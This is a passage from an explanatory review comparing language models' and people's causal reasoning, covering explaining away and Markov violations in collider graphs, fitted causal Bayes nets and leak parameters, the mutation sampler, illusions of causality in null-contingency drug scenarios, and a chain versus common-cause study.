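In the published version, Dettki and colleagues separately examined the two parts of explaining away: lowering the rating of one cause when the other is present, and raising it when the other is absent. No model got both fully right. Gemini clearly lowered its rating when the other cause was present but barely raised it when the other was absent. GPT-4o and Claude raised their ratings strongly when the other cause was absent, but when it was present, GPT-4o lowered its rating only a little and Claude raised its rating. GPT-3.5 also raised its rating when the other cause was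 present, and hardly changed it when the other was absent.

Differences in prompt wording may partly explain these changes. The preprint's sample prompt contrasts high social mobility with low mobility, while the published sample contrasts it with normal mobility. The researchers may also have tested a different version of Gemini, since the preprint gives only "Gemini-Pro" and the published paper specifies Gemini 1.5 Pro. Whatever the cause, a model's reasoning style is not well established if its correlation with people doubles from one version of a study to the next. Of the four models, only GPT-3.5 treated the causes as positively related in both versions.

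The spread of the answers also changed. In the published version, GPT-4o's average answers spanned 95 points, the students' spanned 66, and GPT-3.5's spanned 54, so it is no longer true that every model gave more extreme answers than the students.

The published results on independence also call for caution. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini rated one cause at about 50 whether or not the other was present. A reasoner who understood that the causes are independent but had no idea how common they are would give this answer. So would a model that defaulted to 50 whenever the prompt seemed to contain no useful information. The same models did change their answers once the effect was present, which counts against the simplest version of the default explanation. But since none of them got explaining away fully right, the results do not show that they were following the graph throughout.

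### More than 20 models

The 2026 study by Dettki, Wu and Rehder used the same eleven questions with more than 20 models. It also appeared under the title *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?*, so the two papers are not separate confirmations. The researchers tested each model in eight conditions, combining original or random variable names, prompts with or without irrelevant text, and direct or chain-of-thought prompting.

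The models' answers did not differ significantly between the three cover stories, so Dettki and colleagues pooled them. As in the earlier study, people and models both rated the effect as more likely when more causes were present. The best models' answers had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the students' answers, and chain-of-thought prompting moved many of the weaker models towards that level. The limit of about 0.85 may partly reflect noise in the students' answers, since only 48 people took part.

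The models differed from the students on both errors. The students' explaining away was about 0.1, and the models' was usually much stronger. Most models also had a Markov violation close to 0, but a minority treated the causes as positively related, as people do.

Dettki presented exact counts from the same test, with the original cover stories, at a workshop in December 2025. Of 30 entries, 27 explained away to some degree, and 24 did so more than the students. Dettki counted a difference of more than 5 points on the 100-point scale as a Markov violation, and eight entries had one under direct prompting.

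Two models from 2025 were at opposite extremes. OpenAI's o3 rated one cause the same whether the other was present or absent, but explained away fully once the effect was present. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, treated the causes as related and did not explain away at all. Neither behaved quite like the students, who explained away a little.

The 30 entries probably include fewer than 30 distinct models, because they list GPT-5 (2025) separately for different settings of how much it reasons and how long its answers are. This makes the counts less precise than they look, since similar versions of one model are likely to behave alike and push the totals in one direction.

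The comparison with people is also uneven, because it compares individual models with the average student. Twenty-four of the entries explained away more than that average, but some of the 48 students presumably did too. Counting the students who behaved like the typical model would be more informative. If a third of the students explained away strongly and the rest not at all, for example, the average would be low even though many students reasoned much as the models do.

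Stronger explaining away doesn't mean better reasoning in this test, because without numbers there is no single correct amount. The Markov violation shows more firmly that most models came closer than the students to what the graph requires.

### A high correlation without the same errors

A model's answers can correlate almost perfectly with people's even if the model makes neither of their errors. The table below compares the correct answers for the headache example with invented answers for a group of people who make both errors.

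| Question | Correct answer | Invented human answer |
|---|---|---|
| **How likely is a headache?** | | |
| Neither cause present | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| One cause present | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Both causes present | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| **How likely is flu, if we know nothing about a headache?** | | |
| The person drank | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| The person did not drink | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| **How likely is flu, given a headache?** | | |
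| The person drank | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Alcohol unknown | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| The person did not drink | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| **How likely is flu, given no headache?** | | |
| The person drank | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Alcohol unknown | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| The person did not drink | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The invented people explain away by 0.09, the same amount as the real students, and have a Markov violation of 0.13. A model that answered correctly would explain away by 0.35 and have no Markov violation. Yet the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.99.

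The errors have little effect on the correlation because they barely change the order of the answers. Explaining away too little shrinks the gap between two answers without reversing it. The Markov violation separates two answers that should be equal, but both stay in the middle of the ranking. Most of the correlation comes from easier comparisons, such as whether a headache is more likely with two causes than with none, or whether flu is more likely with a headache than without one.

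Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) gave answers that had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the students' answers, as high as any model's. But Dettki and colleagues found that it explained away strongly and kept the causes independent in all eight conditions.

A model can also share a human error while its judgments correlate weakly with people's. In the published 2025 results, GPT-3.5 was the only model that shared the students' tendency to treat the causes as related, and it had the lowest correlation with them, at 0.39. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also treated the causes as related under direct prompting, where its correlation was only about 0.34. Because these models disagree with people on much else, their Markov violations are poor evidence that they reason as people do. They may just be doing the task badly. By correlation alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro would be the most humanlike of the three, although it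 is the only one that doesn't make this error.

A causal Bayes net can fit people's answers closely even when those answers contain the same error. Dettki's fitted nets predicted the students' left-out answers with an R² of 0.937, although the students' answers contained a Markov violation, which no net with two independent causes can produce. The fit was still close because only two of the eleven questions test independence directly.

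Testing whether a model shares a human bias therefore requires measuring the direction of the bias as well as its size. GPT-4o's small violation in the preprint would have counted as a bias under the later measure, even though GPT-4o treated the causes as excluding each other and the students treated them as going together.

### One graph and one group of students

All these results come from a single graph, the collider, in which two causes share an effect. People also violate the Markov condition in other graphs, including chains and graphs in which one cause has several effects. A model that treats a collider's two causes as independent might still use the first variable in a chain to predict the last, even when the middle one is given. Dettki and colleagues also note that psychologists have tested people on causes that prevent an effect, causes that work only in combination, and systems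 with more than three variables. Their studies of models included none of these.

The three papers also compare models with the same 48 students. If those students were unusual, or the slider distorted their answers, all three comparisons would be off by the same amount, so the papers are closer to one growing study than to three independent ones. Dettki and colleagues had no human answers for the prompts with random names or irrelevant text, so they could only compare the models' answers to those prompts with answers from students who had read the ordinary stories. Irrelevant text might well have changed the students' answers too.

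The models named in the papers date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer ones generally did better than the older and smaller ones. Models now in use are unlikely to have gone back to treating independent causes as related, but these studies cannot confirm this.

The prompts also do not specify whether to consider causes the story does not mention. The students and the models may therefore have differed in explaining away partly because they made different assumptions about the story, even if both reasoned correctly from those assumptions.

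## Do models allow for causes that nobody mentioned?

The sociology story names two causes of high social mobility, high urbanisation and low interest in religion. Good schools could also raise mobility, but the story doesn't mention them. Someone with a closed reading assumes that only the two named causes matter. Someone with an open reading assumes that other things may also produce or prevent the effect. They can give very different answers to the same question even if both calculate correctly. Nobody asked the students or the models which reading they had adopted, so researchers have inferred it from their answers.

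### From answers to assumptions

Suppose someone rates the likelihood of an effect at 25 out of 100 when neither cause is present, 70 when one is present, and 90 when both are. A noisy-OR with a leak of 0.1 and strengths of 0.8 gives 10, 82 and 96, which misses by 15, 12 and 6 points. With a leak of 0.25 and strengths of 0.6, it gives 25, 70 and 88, which misses only the last rating, by 2 points. The better-fitting leak of 0.25 implies that this person expects the effect a quarter of the time even without the named causes.

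Fitting a causal Bayes net means doing this for all eleven questions at once. A computer adjusts the leak, the strength of the causes and how common each cause is until the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. Researchers can also let the two causes have different strengths, which adds a fourth number. Because only three or four numbers have to account for eleven answers, a net can fail to fit. But the leak is only inferred from the answers, so anything else that pushes them in the same direction will look like a belief in unmentioned causes.

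### Four models in 2025

In their 2025 preprint, Dettki and colleagues fitted a separate net to each of the 48 students. For each model, they fitted one to each of twelve versions of the materials. They used a logistic curve instead of the noisy-OR:

P(E=1 | C1, C2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w1C1 + w2C2 + wE))

Here C1 and C2 equal 1 when the cause is present and −1, not 0, when it is absent, so the leak is the probability with both causes set to −1, not the background term wE alone. For the average student, w1 and w2 are both 1.06 and wE is 0.91, so the sum is 0.91 − 2.12 = −1.21, which the formula converts to a probability of 0.23. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table, which are approximate because they come from averaged parameters.

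| | Effect with neither cause | Effect with one cause | Effect with both causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.01 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

GPT-4o and Claude answered almost as if only the named causes could produce the effect. GPT-3.5 and Gemini allowed for other causes more than the students did, but their results are less reliable. Their answers correlated at only 0.66 and 0.56 with the fitted nets, compared with 0.77 for the students, and Gemini's answers changed greatly in the published version of the study.

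The fits also showed that the students treated the two causes as about equally strong, while every model treated them as clearly unequal. Allowing unequal strengths improved the fit for all four models but not for the students. Dettki and colleagues infer that the models used knowledge of economics, weather and society. So a model with a leak near zero, which predicts no effect without the named causes, may still use outside knowledge in estimating how strong those causes are.

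### Background-adjusted causal strength

For their 2026 study of more than 20 models, Dettki and colleagues returned to the noisy-OR and summarised each fit in one number, the background-adjusted causal strength:

Background-adjusted causal strength = (m1 + m2)/2 − b

The score is the average strength of the named causes minus the leak. It ranges from 1, when the named causes always produce the effect and nothing else does, to −1, when the named causes never produce the effect but it always occurs anyway. The headache example, with strengths of 0.8 and a leak of 0.1, scores 0.7.

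Most models scored higher than people. The fitted numbers appear in a master's thesis on the same experiment, where Dettki (2025), in *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*, called the index "leak-adjusted determinacy". These are some of the results under direct prompting with the original cover stories:

| | Leak | Average strength | Background-adjusted strength | Leave-one-out R² |
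|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning (2025) | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.946 |
| o3 (2025) | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.935 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.937 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.632 |
| Students | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.937 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (2025) | 0.54 | 0.41 | −0.13 | 0.277 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 0.61 | 0.44 | −0.18 | 0.566 |

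Of the 29 model entries, 22 scored above the students. The text of the thesis gives the students' score as about 0.45, while the fitted leak and strength give 0.39. The count is the same with either figure. The seven entries that scored below the students are GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, three older or smaller Claude models, and the two smallest versions of GPT-5 set to reason as little as possible.

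The students scored low because they expected the effect to occur about a quarter of the time without either cause, and expected a named cause to fail fairly often. An open reading can explain both expectations, since unmentioned things can prevent an effect as well as produce it. But the index can't separate the two, and models with similar scores can differ greatly. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.1 have similar scores, but GPT-4's fitted net has almost no leak, one strong cause (0.90) and one very weak one (0.13), while Claude's has two fairly strong causes and a noticeable leak.

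The last column shows how well a net fitted to ten questions predicts the eleventh. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score of 0.277 means that no single net describes its answers well, so its leak of 0.54 is probably weak evidence of what it assumed. The students' score of 0.937 suggests that their answers follow from one set of assumptions, though this probably describes the average student better than any individual. For many models, the held-out score is unexpectedly higher than the score on the answers used for fitting (0.88 compared with 0.67 for Gemini 1.5 Pro). This is probably because the held-out test uses one average answer per question, which removes the scatter between versions.

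### Could an open reading explain the human errors?

Weak explaining away is reasonable if a reasoner allows for causes that nobody mentioned. As the previous section showed, a reasoner who thinks each cause is present half the time, and who assumes a leak of 0.4 and strengths of 0.5, should explain away by only 0.09, the same amount as the students. Learning about one cause should change belief in the other only a little, because many other things could have produced the effect.

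Part of what psychologists call a bias may therefore be a different reading of the question. But this reasoner expects the effect 40% of the time when neither cause is present, while the students' fitted value for that probability, the leak, is only 0.24. We used the students' own fitted parameters to calculate how much they should explain away, and got about 0.18 from the 2025 averages and about 0.19 from the later noisy-OR fit. Neither figure appears in the papers, and the first uses averages that may not describe any single student. But the two figures are close, and they suggest that the students explained away about half as much as their own assumptions required.

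The same calculation for Gemini 2.5 Pro gives 0.51. An open reading could therefore explain most, but not all, of the gap between that model and the students. The true shortfall may be larger, because the students' leak was estimated partly from the same answers that showed weak explaining away. If this inflated the estimate, their real assumptions implied more explaining away than 0.19.

People who avoid extreme answers could also appear to have an open reading. Kolvoort and colleagues list conservative inferences as a third known human error, alongside Markov violations and weak explaining away, and the slider that started at 50 may have made this one worse. But caution alone can't explain the result. A reasoner with a fully closed reading and perfectly reliable causes should explain away by 0.50. Pulling every answer towards 50 until that fell to 0.09 would squeeze all the answers into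 a range of 18 points, whereas the students' average answers spanned 66.

Neither an open reading nor caution can produce a Markov violation, because the leak doesn't affect how many drinkers have flu, and pulling two equal answers towards 50 leaves them equal. Averaging over students with different assumptions can't produce one either, because every student answered both questions, and a student who thought the causes were independent would give the same answer to both.

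The violation requires a link between the causes, but even a weak link can have a large effect. Suppose the average student has the fitted leak and strength but also rates one cause at 58% when the other is present and 47% when it is absent. Explaining away then falls from 0.19 to just under 0.10. This is again only a calculation, with a link chosen for illustration, but it shows that an open reading and a slight belief that the causes go together could jointly produce both human errors.

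A link of this kind can also distort the fitted leak. According to Dettki, the models that explained away strongly and kept the causes independent had leaks of 0 to 0.1, while those with Markov violations or weak explaining away had leaks of 0.15 to 0.62. The leak can't be causing the violations. A net with two independent causes can't represent a link between them, but raising the leak lets it match the weak explaining away. Some of the high leaks may therefore reflect an association between the causes rather than an allowance for unmentioned ones.

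### Where would the link come from?

Psychologists have proposed several explanations, which lead to different expectations about language models.

One possible explanation for why people think one cause makes another less likely is that they imagine something the experimenter left out. *Discounting and Augmentation in Causal Conditional Reasoning* gives the example of rain and a sprinkler, which both make the ground wet but may seem to exclude each other because nobody turns on a sprinkler in the rain. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that this explanation holds in general. Oversleeping and a car breakdown can each make someone late for work, but it is hard to think of a sensible reason why one should make the other less likely.

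Park and Sloman (2013) argued that people's beliefs about mechanisms determine whether they respect the Markov condition, and Mayrhofer and Waldmann (2016) studied related assumptions about whether causes are necessary or sufficient. Hidden mechanisms best explain violations of the condition in a common cause graph. If vaccination sometimes stops chicken pox from causing either fever or spots, a chicken pox patient without spots is less likely to have a fever. In a collider, a hidden factor would have to influence the causes themselves to make them occur together, as winter holidays might bring both flu and alcohol. A factor that only blocks both causes from working would not do this.

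If a model's Markov violations came from knowledge about the subject, they should disappear when random strings replace the variable names. But Dettki found that GPT-3.5 still treated the causes as positively related when the names were random, as it did in every other condition. This is evidence against the violations coming from a specific belief about cities and religion, though not against a general assumption that some unmentioned factor influences both causes.

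The instructions may also suggest a link between the causes, or at least fail to rule one out. Students and models read that each cause can bring about the effect independently. That statement describes how the causes work and leaves open how often they occur together. Smoking and drinking, for example, can each damage a person's health independently, and smokers may still drink more than other people. Dettki, however, takes it to mean that a correct reasoner should show no Markov violation. The students, but not the models, also saw a diagram with no arrow between the causes.

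A second explanation is Rehder and Waldmann's rich-get-richer principle, an associative habit that involves no hidden mechanism. One might expect a system trained on text to show this habit more strongly than people do, because words for connected things occur near each other in text. GPT-3.5 fits that expectation, but most of the models from 2025 do not.

The third explanation is that people reason correctly but stop too soon. Davis and Rehder, in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning* (2020), call their version the mutation sampler. As *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* explains, it assumes that people think of concrete cases, each a complete state of the system. With flu, alcohol and headache there are eight. A person who wants to know how likely flu is in someone who has been drinking would proceed like this:

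1. Start with a case in which everything fits together, with all three things present or all three absent. Here the person starts with all three present.
2. Imagine changing one thing, such as removing the flu.
3. Compare the two cases. If the new one is more probable, move to it. If it is less probable, move only some of the time, according to the ratio of the two probabilities. With the numbers from the headache example, removing the flu lowers the probability from 0.241 to 0.205, so the person makes this move 85% of the time. Removing the headache lowers it to 0.009, so the person makes that move only 4% of the time.
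4. Repeat a few times and count the cases, counting the current one again whenever a change is rejected.
5. Answer from the count. Among the cases with alcohol, find the share that also have flu.

Suppose the person counts four cases: the starting case, the same case again after rejecting a change, a case without flu, and the starting case again. All four include alcohol and three include flu, so the person answers 75%, but the correct answer is 50%. The person has committed a Markov violation without believing that flu and alcohol are linked, because the search began with both present. The surplus of cases with everything present also raises the rating of flu when the person knows about the headache too, which weakens explaining away. After thousands of steps, the starting point would no longer matter and both errors would disappear.

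Davis and Rehder found some support for the mutation sampler when participants put together sets of cases that they considered representative of a causal system. The sets contained the biases that the sampler predicts. Kolvoort, Temme and van Maanen (2023), in *The Bayesian Mutation Sampler Explains Distributions of Causal Judgments*, found that the original sampler predicts people's average answers but not how those answers are distributed, and they added a general prior expectation to correct this.

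In the 2025 preprint, Dettki and colleagues fitted the sampler to the same answers they had used to fit their nets. The best-fitting number of samples was 3.7 for the students, 2.2 for GPT-3.5, 2.9 for Gemini Pro, 4.3 for Claude 3 Opus and 5.2 for GPT-4o. They compared the sampler with the best ordinary net using the Akaike information criterion, a score that falls with closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. The sampler improved the score by about 9 points for GPT-3.5 and 8 for Gemini, but by only 1.4 for the students and 0.4 for Claude. For GPT-4o, it made the score slightly worse. The sampler therefore helped most with the two models that failed to explain away, though these are averages, and a small gain repeated across 48 students can still be meaningful.

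If models reason from a limited number of samples, the two errors should appear together and shrink as a model does more computation. Chain-of-thought prompting does reduce both in several small models. GPT-4.1 mini (2025) is harder to explain, because in Dettki's charts it violated the Markov condition more than the students did, yet it was also among the models that explained away most strongly. A model that drew too few samples, or relied on simple association, should have had trouble with both. Even a good fit would not prove that a model samples cases, since the fitted number only describes the pattern of its answers.

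The prompts never said whether unmentioned causes count. Researchers could easily test whether the students were allowing for such causes by adding a sentence saying that nothing else influences the effect, and giving the new prompts to both people and models. If the students had been allowing for other causes, their leak should fall and their explaining away should strengthen, while any Markov violation should stay the same.

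## Do models misjudge the strength of a cause as people do?

In the collider experiments run on language models, the prompt describes the causes and gives no data. In other experiments, psychologists show people records of individual cases, such as patients who did or did not take a drug, and ask how well the supposed cause works. People often see an effect where the records show none. Three models from 2024 did too, but weaknesses in the experiment make that result hard to interpret.

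### Measuring the strength of a cause

Suppose that 200 people have the same illness and half of them take a pill:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take the pill | 40 | 60 |

Forty people took the pill and got better, which might sound promising. But just as many recovered without it. The usual measure of the relationship, called ΔP ("delta P"), is the difference between the two recovery rates:

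ΔP = P(recovery | pill) − P(recovery | no pill) = 0.40 − 0.40 = 0

A positive ΔP suggests that the pill helps, and a negative one suggests that it prevents recovery. When ΔP is 0, psychologists call the data a null contingency.

Patricia Cheng's causal power adjusts ΔP for the patients who would have recovered anyway, since the pill cannot show any benefit in them:

Causal power = ΔP / (1 − P(recovery | no pill)) = 0 / 0.60 = 0

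Causal power is the pill's strength in a noisy-OR whose leak is the recovery rate without the pill. The two measures differ when the pill works. If 70 of the 100 people who took it had recovered, ΔP would be 0.30 and causal power 0.50, because the pill would have cured half of the 60 people who would otherwise have stayed ill. If the recovery rates are equal, both measures are 0, except that causal power is undefined when everyone recovers without the pill. Both measures assume that the two groups are otherwise alike. If sicker people were more likely to take the pill, equal recovery rates could hide a real benefit.

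### What people see in a null contingency

*Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard experiment. Participants imagine that they are doctors and read the records of fictitious patients, usually 40 to 50, one at a time. They then rate the drug from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective). When patients recover as often without the drug as with it (a null contingency), people still tend to rate it above 0, an error known as the illusion of causality.

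The illusion is stronger when the outcome is common. For example, people are more likely to believe that a useless drug works if 75% of patients recover than if 25% do. In *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory*, Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey (2019) cite an experiment by Alloy and Abramson in which pressing a button had no effect on a green light. Participants overestimated their control more when the light came on often. *Causal illusions in the classroom* reports that the effect also appears when people see only one case a day for 24 days.

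People also overestimate the strength of a cause when it is present often. If most patients take the drug, more of them will take it and recover by coincidence, and people give these cases extra weight. Matute and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why alternative treatments are popular for back pain, which often goes away by itself. Treatments without side effects are also easy to take often, so people rarely see what happens without them.

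The size of the illusion depends partly on the rating scale. In *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023) told participants about a machine that had a light and sometimes gave a man electric shocks. The shocks were equally likely whether the light was on or off. Some participants used a one-sided scale from "no effect" (0) to "definitely causes shock" (100). Others used a two-sided scale that extended down to "definitely prevents shock" (−100).

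| | Light and shock each present in 75% of trials | Light and shock each present in 50% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with both light and shock, out of 32 | 18 | 8 |
| Average rating, one-sided scale | 57 | 43 |
| Average rating, two-sided scale | 39 | 17 |

On a one-sided scale, the correct answer is the lowest point. People are reluctant to choose the end of a scale, and any mistake can only raise the average. Someone answering at random would average 50 on this scale and 0 on the two-sided one. But ratings stayed above 0 on the two-sided scale too, so the illusion is not just an effect of using a one-sided scale.

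Ng and colleagues also asked participants how many shocks they would expect in 100 trials with the light on and in 100 with it off. In the 50% version, the average answers were 53 and 47, close to the correct answer of 50 for both. Participants had learned the rates fairly well but still rated the light as a cause. Ng and colleagues conclude that people have trouble combining the two rates into a judgment. In the 75% version, participants were less accurate about the rates, expecting 72 shocks with the light on and only 45 with it off.

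Another explanation is that people have not seen enough cases. Matute and colleagues simulated the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a simple account of learning that adjusts the strength of an association after each unexpected outcome. At first, recoveries that happen alongside the drug strengthen its association with recovery. After many more cases, this association shrinks towards 0, most slowly when both drug and recovery are common.

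This account implies that people who stop looking at records early should have stronger illusions. Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2021), in *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality*, let participants choose how many records to see, up to 90. Participants who decided on less evidence in a separate task tended to have stronger illusions, but the results suggest that seeing fewer records was not the reason.

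### Three models and 1,000 null contingencies

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adapted the medical version of this experiment for GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. Its 1,000 scenarios each had 20 to 100 patients and a null contingency. The model received all the records for a scenario in one list and had to give a rating from 0 to 100 without explaining it. The instructions closely followed those of Moreno-Fernández and colleagues, including the scale, on which 50 meant "quite effective".

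The scenarios used 100 pairs of treatments and conditions. Some had invented names, such as "Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn", and some had placeholders, such as "Medicine Y" for "Disease X". The rest used alternative treatments or established drugs, such as paracetamol for fever.

| | Mean rating | Median rating | Ratings of 0, ten runs per scenario | Ratings of 0, one run per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
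| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 75 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 50 | 4.6% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 50 | 20.5% | 28.5% |

The last column comes from an earlier version of the study, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024), which ran each scenario once at the models' default temperature. The shares in the column before it are probably lower because Carro and colleagues appear to have averaged the ten answers to each scenario, and an average is 0 only if all ten answers are 0.

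Ratings were no lower for invented and placeholder names, and if anything slightly higher. A model that has read about paracetamol has good reason to rate it above 0, whatever a short list of patients suggests, but it has no such reason for an invented name like Glimber.

In one of the 2024 paper's two other tests, the same models wrote news headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about meaningless correlations. When they wrote as journalists, 17.5% of Claude's headlines claimed or suggested causation, compared with 28.9% of Gemini's and 35.4% of GPT-4o mini's. An earlier study found exaggerated causal claims in 22% of press releases written by people, but those releases covered different research. *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, by the same group, reports the same headline test, so it is not separate confirmation.

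In the other test, the models read two accounts of a superstition, such as a broken mirror bringing seven years of bad luck. One account placed the bad luck before the supposed cause, and the other mentioned a more plausible cause. The models then rated how likely the outcome was, given the supposed cause. GPT-4o mini averaged 57, Claude 27 and Gemini 14. These ratings are weak evidence of superstition, because bad luck can follow a broken mirror without the mirror having caused it.

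### Does a rating above 0 show an error?

Carro and colleagues conclude that the models probably reproduce causal language without understanding causality. But people make the same kind of error, and few would conclude from it that people don't understand causes. The study's design also leaves several other explanations open.

Carro and colleagues did not test people on their scenarios, and they do not consider existing human results a fair baseline. Participants in Ng and colleagues' study averaged 57 and 43 on a one-sided scale, between GPT-4o mini's ratings and those of the other two models. But those participants saw a different story and got the information one case at a time, so comparing these results can't show whether a model is more or less prone to the illusion than people are.

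The scale may have raised the models' ratings, as it raised people's. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme answers. The median of 50 for Claude and Gemini might also be a default answer when a model is uncertain, since related models gave about 50 in the collider study when they had little information. But avoiding extremes can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini gave a rating of 0 more than a quarter of the time in the single-run test.

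The models also had to answer without chain-of-thought. Doing the task properly means sorting up to 100 patients into four groups, calculating two recovery rates and comparing them. People can get the rates roughly right and still misjudge the cause, but nobody asked the models for the rates, so they may have miscounted instead. Letting a model write out its working, and asking for the two rates separately, would help to distinguish miscounting from misjudging the cause.

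In every scenario, the outcome was equally likely with or without the supposed cause, so it is also unclear how much the ratings depended on the data. If GPT-4o mini rated a useless drug 76 and an effective one 95, it would be using the records but rating everything too highly, whereas a rating of 76 for both would mean it was ignoring the records.

A perfectly rational reasoner might also answer above 0, because a small number of patients can't prove that a drug has no effect. Such a reasoner could assume a noisy-OR in which the drug can't do harm, and initially consider every leak and every strength from 0 to 1 equally likely. The table shows this reasoner's average estimate of the drug's strength after seeing the data. None of the papers includes this calculation.

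| Recovered with the drug | Recovered without the drug | Average estimate of strength |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.38 |
| 13 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 0.34 |
| 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0.23 |
| 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.08 |

The estimate must average above 0 because negative values are impossible and some positive values still fit the data. It is higher when most patients recover even without the drug, because the few who stay ill provide little evidence about whether the drug works.

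The second row matches Carro and colleagues' summary of a sample scenario. On a 100-point scale, this reasoner would rate the drug at 34, close to Gemini's average of 33 and not far below Claude's 41. GPT-4o mini's 76 is much too high to explain this way. The similarity to Gemini and Claude may be a coincidence, because this reasoner would never answer exactly 0 and would give lower ratings as the number of patients grew. Carro and colleagues do not report whether the models' ratings fell for longer lists of patients.

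The same argument explains only part of the human illusion. Given Ng and colleagues' data, this reasoner would give ratings of about 32 in the 75% version and 21 in the 50% version, while people gave 57 and 43. On the two-sided scale, someone who initially thought the light equally likely to cause or prevent shocks would average 0 in the 50% version, where people averaged 17.

Errors in the 2025 paper add to the uncertainty. The means, medians and standard deviations at temperatures 0 and 1 are identical to two decimal places for all three models, so one set is probably a copying mistake. The results at the default temperature are similar, which suggests the averages are about right.

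The sample scenario is also inconsistent. According to the summary, half of the 32 patients took the drug and 26 recovered. In the printed list, 26 took the drug and half recovered. Recovery is unrelated to the drug in both versions, but it is unclear how common the drug and recovery were. These frequencies strongly affect people's ratings.

The list also begins with 13 patients in a row who took the drug and recovered, whereas researchers normally shuffle the cases in experiments with people. Carro and colleagues themselves suggest that seeing such cases first might raise the ratings.

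When they had to answer immediately, three models from 2024 usually rated useless treatments as at least somewhat effective. No one appears to have published a replication with the reasoning models of 2025 or 2026, which might well do better because they can work through the counts before answering.

### A stronger link in a chain

An older study, *Chain Versus Common Cause* (Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues, 2024), put the same questions to people and models. It tested whether people judge a causal link differently when it belongs to a different causal graph. Some participants read about a chain, in which high interest rates lead to more loan defaults, which lead to more inflation. Others read about a common cause, in which loan defaults lead to both high interest rates and more inflation. A third group read only that loan defaults lead to inflation. All three groups rated how likely it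 was that more loan defaults lead to more inflation.

Keshmirian and colleagues also used two other stories, one about the criminalisation of sex work and one about aliens. They recruited 329 people online and excluded six. Different theories predicted different results. If people think a cause divides a fixed amount of influence among its effects, they should rate the link lower in the common cause graph. If they think a cause with several bad effects must be powerful, they should rate the link higher in that graph. If they see the middle of a chain as the mechanism that connects its two ends, they should rate the link highest in the chain.

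The third prediction fitted best, although it was the only one that Keshmirian and colleagues had not registered in advance. They then gave the same stories to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Luminous Supreme Control, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha. All three were available by 2023.

| Difference in average rating | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Chain compared with common cause | 8.7 points higher | 3.0 points higher |
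| Chain compared with the single link | 7.5 points higher | 12.2 points higher |
| Common cause compared with the single link | No significant difference | About 10 points higher |

People and models both rated the link highest in the chain. People rated it about the same in the common cause graph as when it stood alone, while the models rated it about 10 points higher. Most of the models' increase for the chain therefore appeared whenever a third variable was mentioned, and only about 3 points were specific to the chain.

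The human effect is also fairly uncertain. Both differences between the chain and the other conditions were statistically significant (p = 0.010 and p = 0.014). But Keshmirian and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference versus no difference. Values below 1 favour no difference, and theirs were 0.71 and 0.86.

Keshmirian and colleagues call the higher rating a bias because the Markov condition makes the graph's other variable irrelevant to inflation once loan defaults are known. But the condition applies within one graph whose numbers are fixed. The participants got no numbers, and each saw only one version of a story. They could reasonably have assumed that the link was stronger in the chain, perhaps because a story that explains more about how things happen seemed more believable. The result is stronger evidence that the graph influences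 people's judgments than that it makes those judgments wrong.

How closely the models resembled people depended on temperature. Keshmirian and colleagues tested temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and collected 100 answers to each question at each step. At temperature 0, GPT-4 showed no difference between the chain and the common cause, and the other two models showed little. Between 1.0 and 1.9, the difference in all three models was close to the human one. Above 1.9, the answers became too random.

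An invented example shows how temperature can reveal a difference between the graphs. Suppose that a model gives the answer 70 a probability of 60% for both graphs. For the chain, it gives 80 a probability of 30% and 60 a probability of 10%, and for the common cause these two probabilities are reversed. At temperature 0, the model always answers 70, so the graphs seem to make no difference. At temperature 1, its answers average 72 for the chain and 68 for the common cause. At temperature 2, the probabilities move closer together and the gap shrinks from 4 points to about 3.

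So a single answer at temperature 0 can miss a tendency in the model's less likely answers. But trying many temperatures also gives the models more chances to match people. Keshmirian and colleagues measured the difference as a distance between two sets of answers. This distance is never negative, and random variation alone makes it larger than 0. Randomness probably doesn't explain the whole match, because at the highest temperatures the distances for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Luminous fell below the human one.

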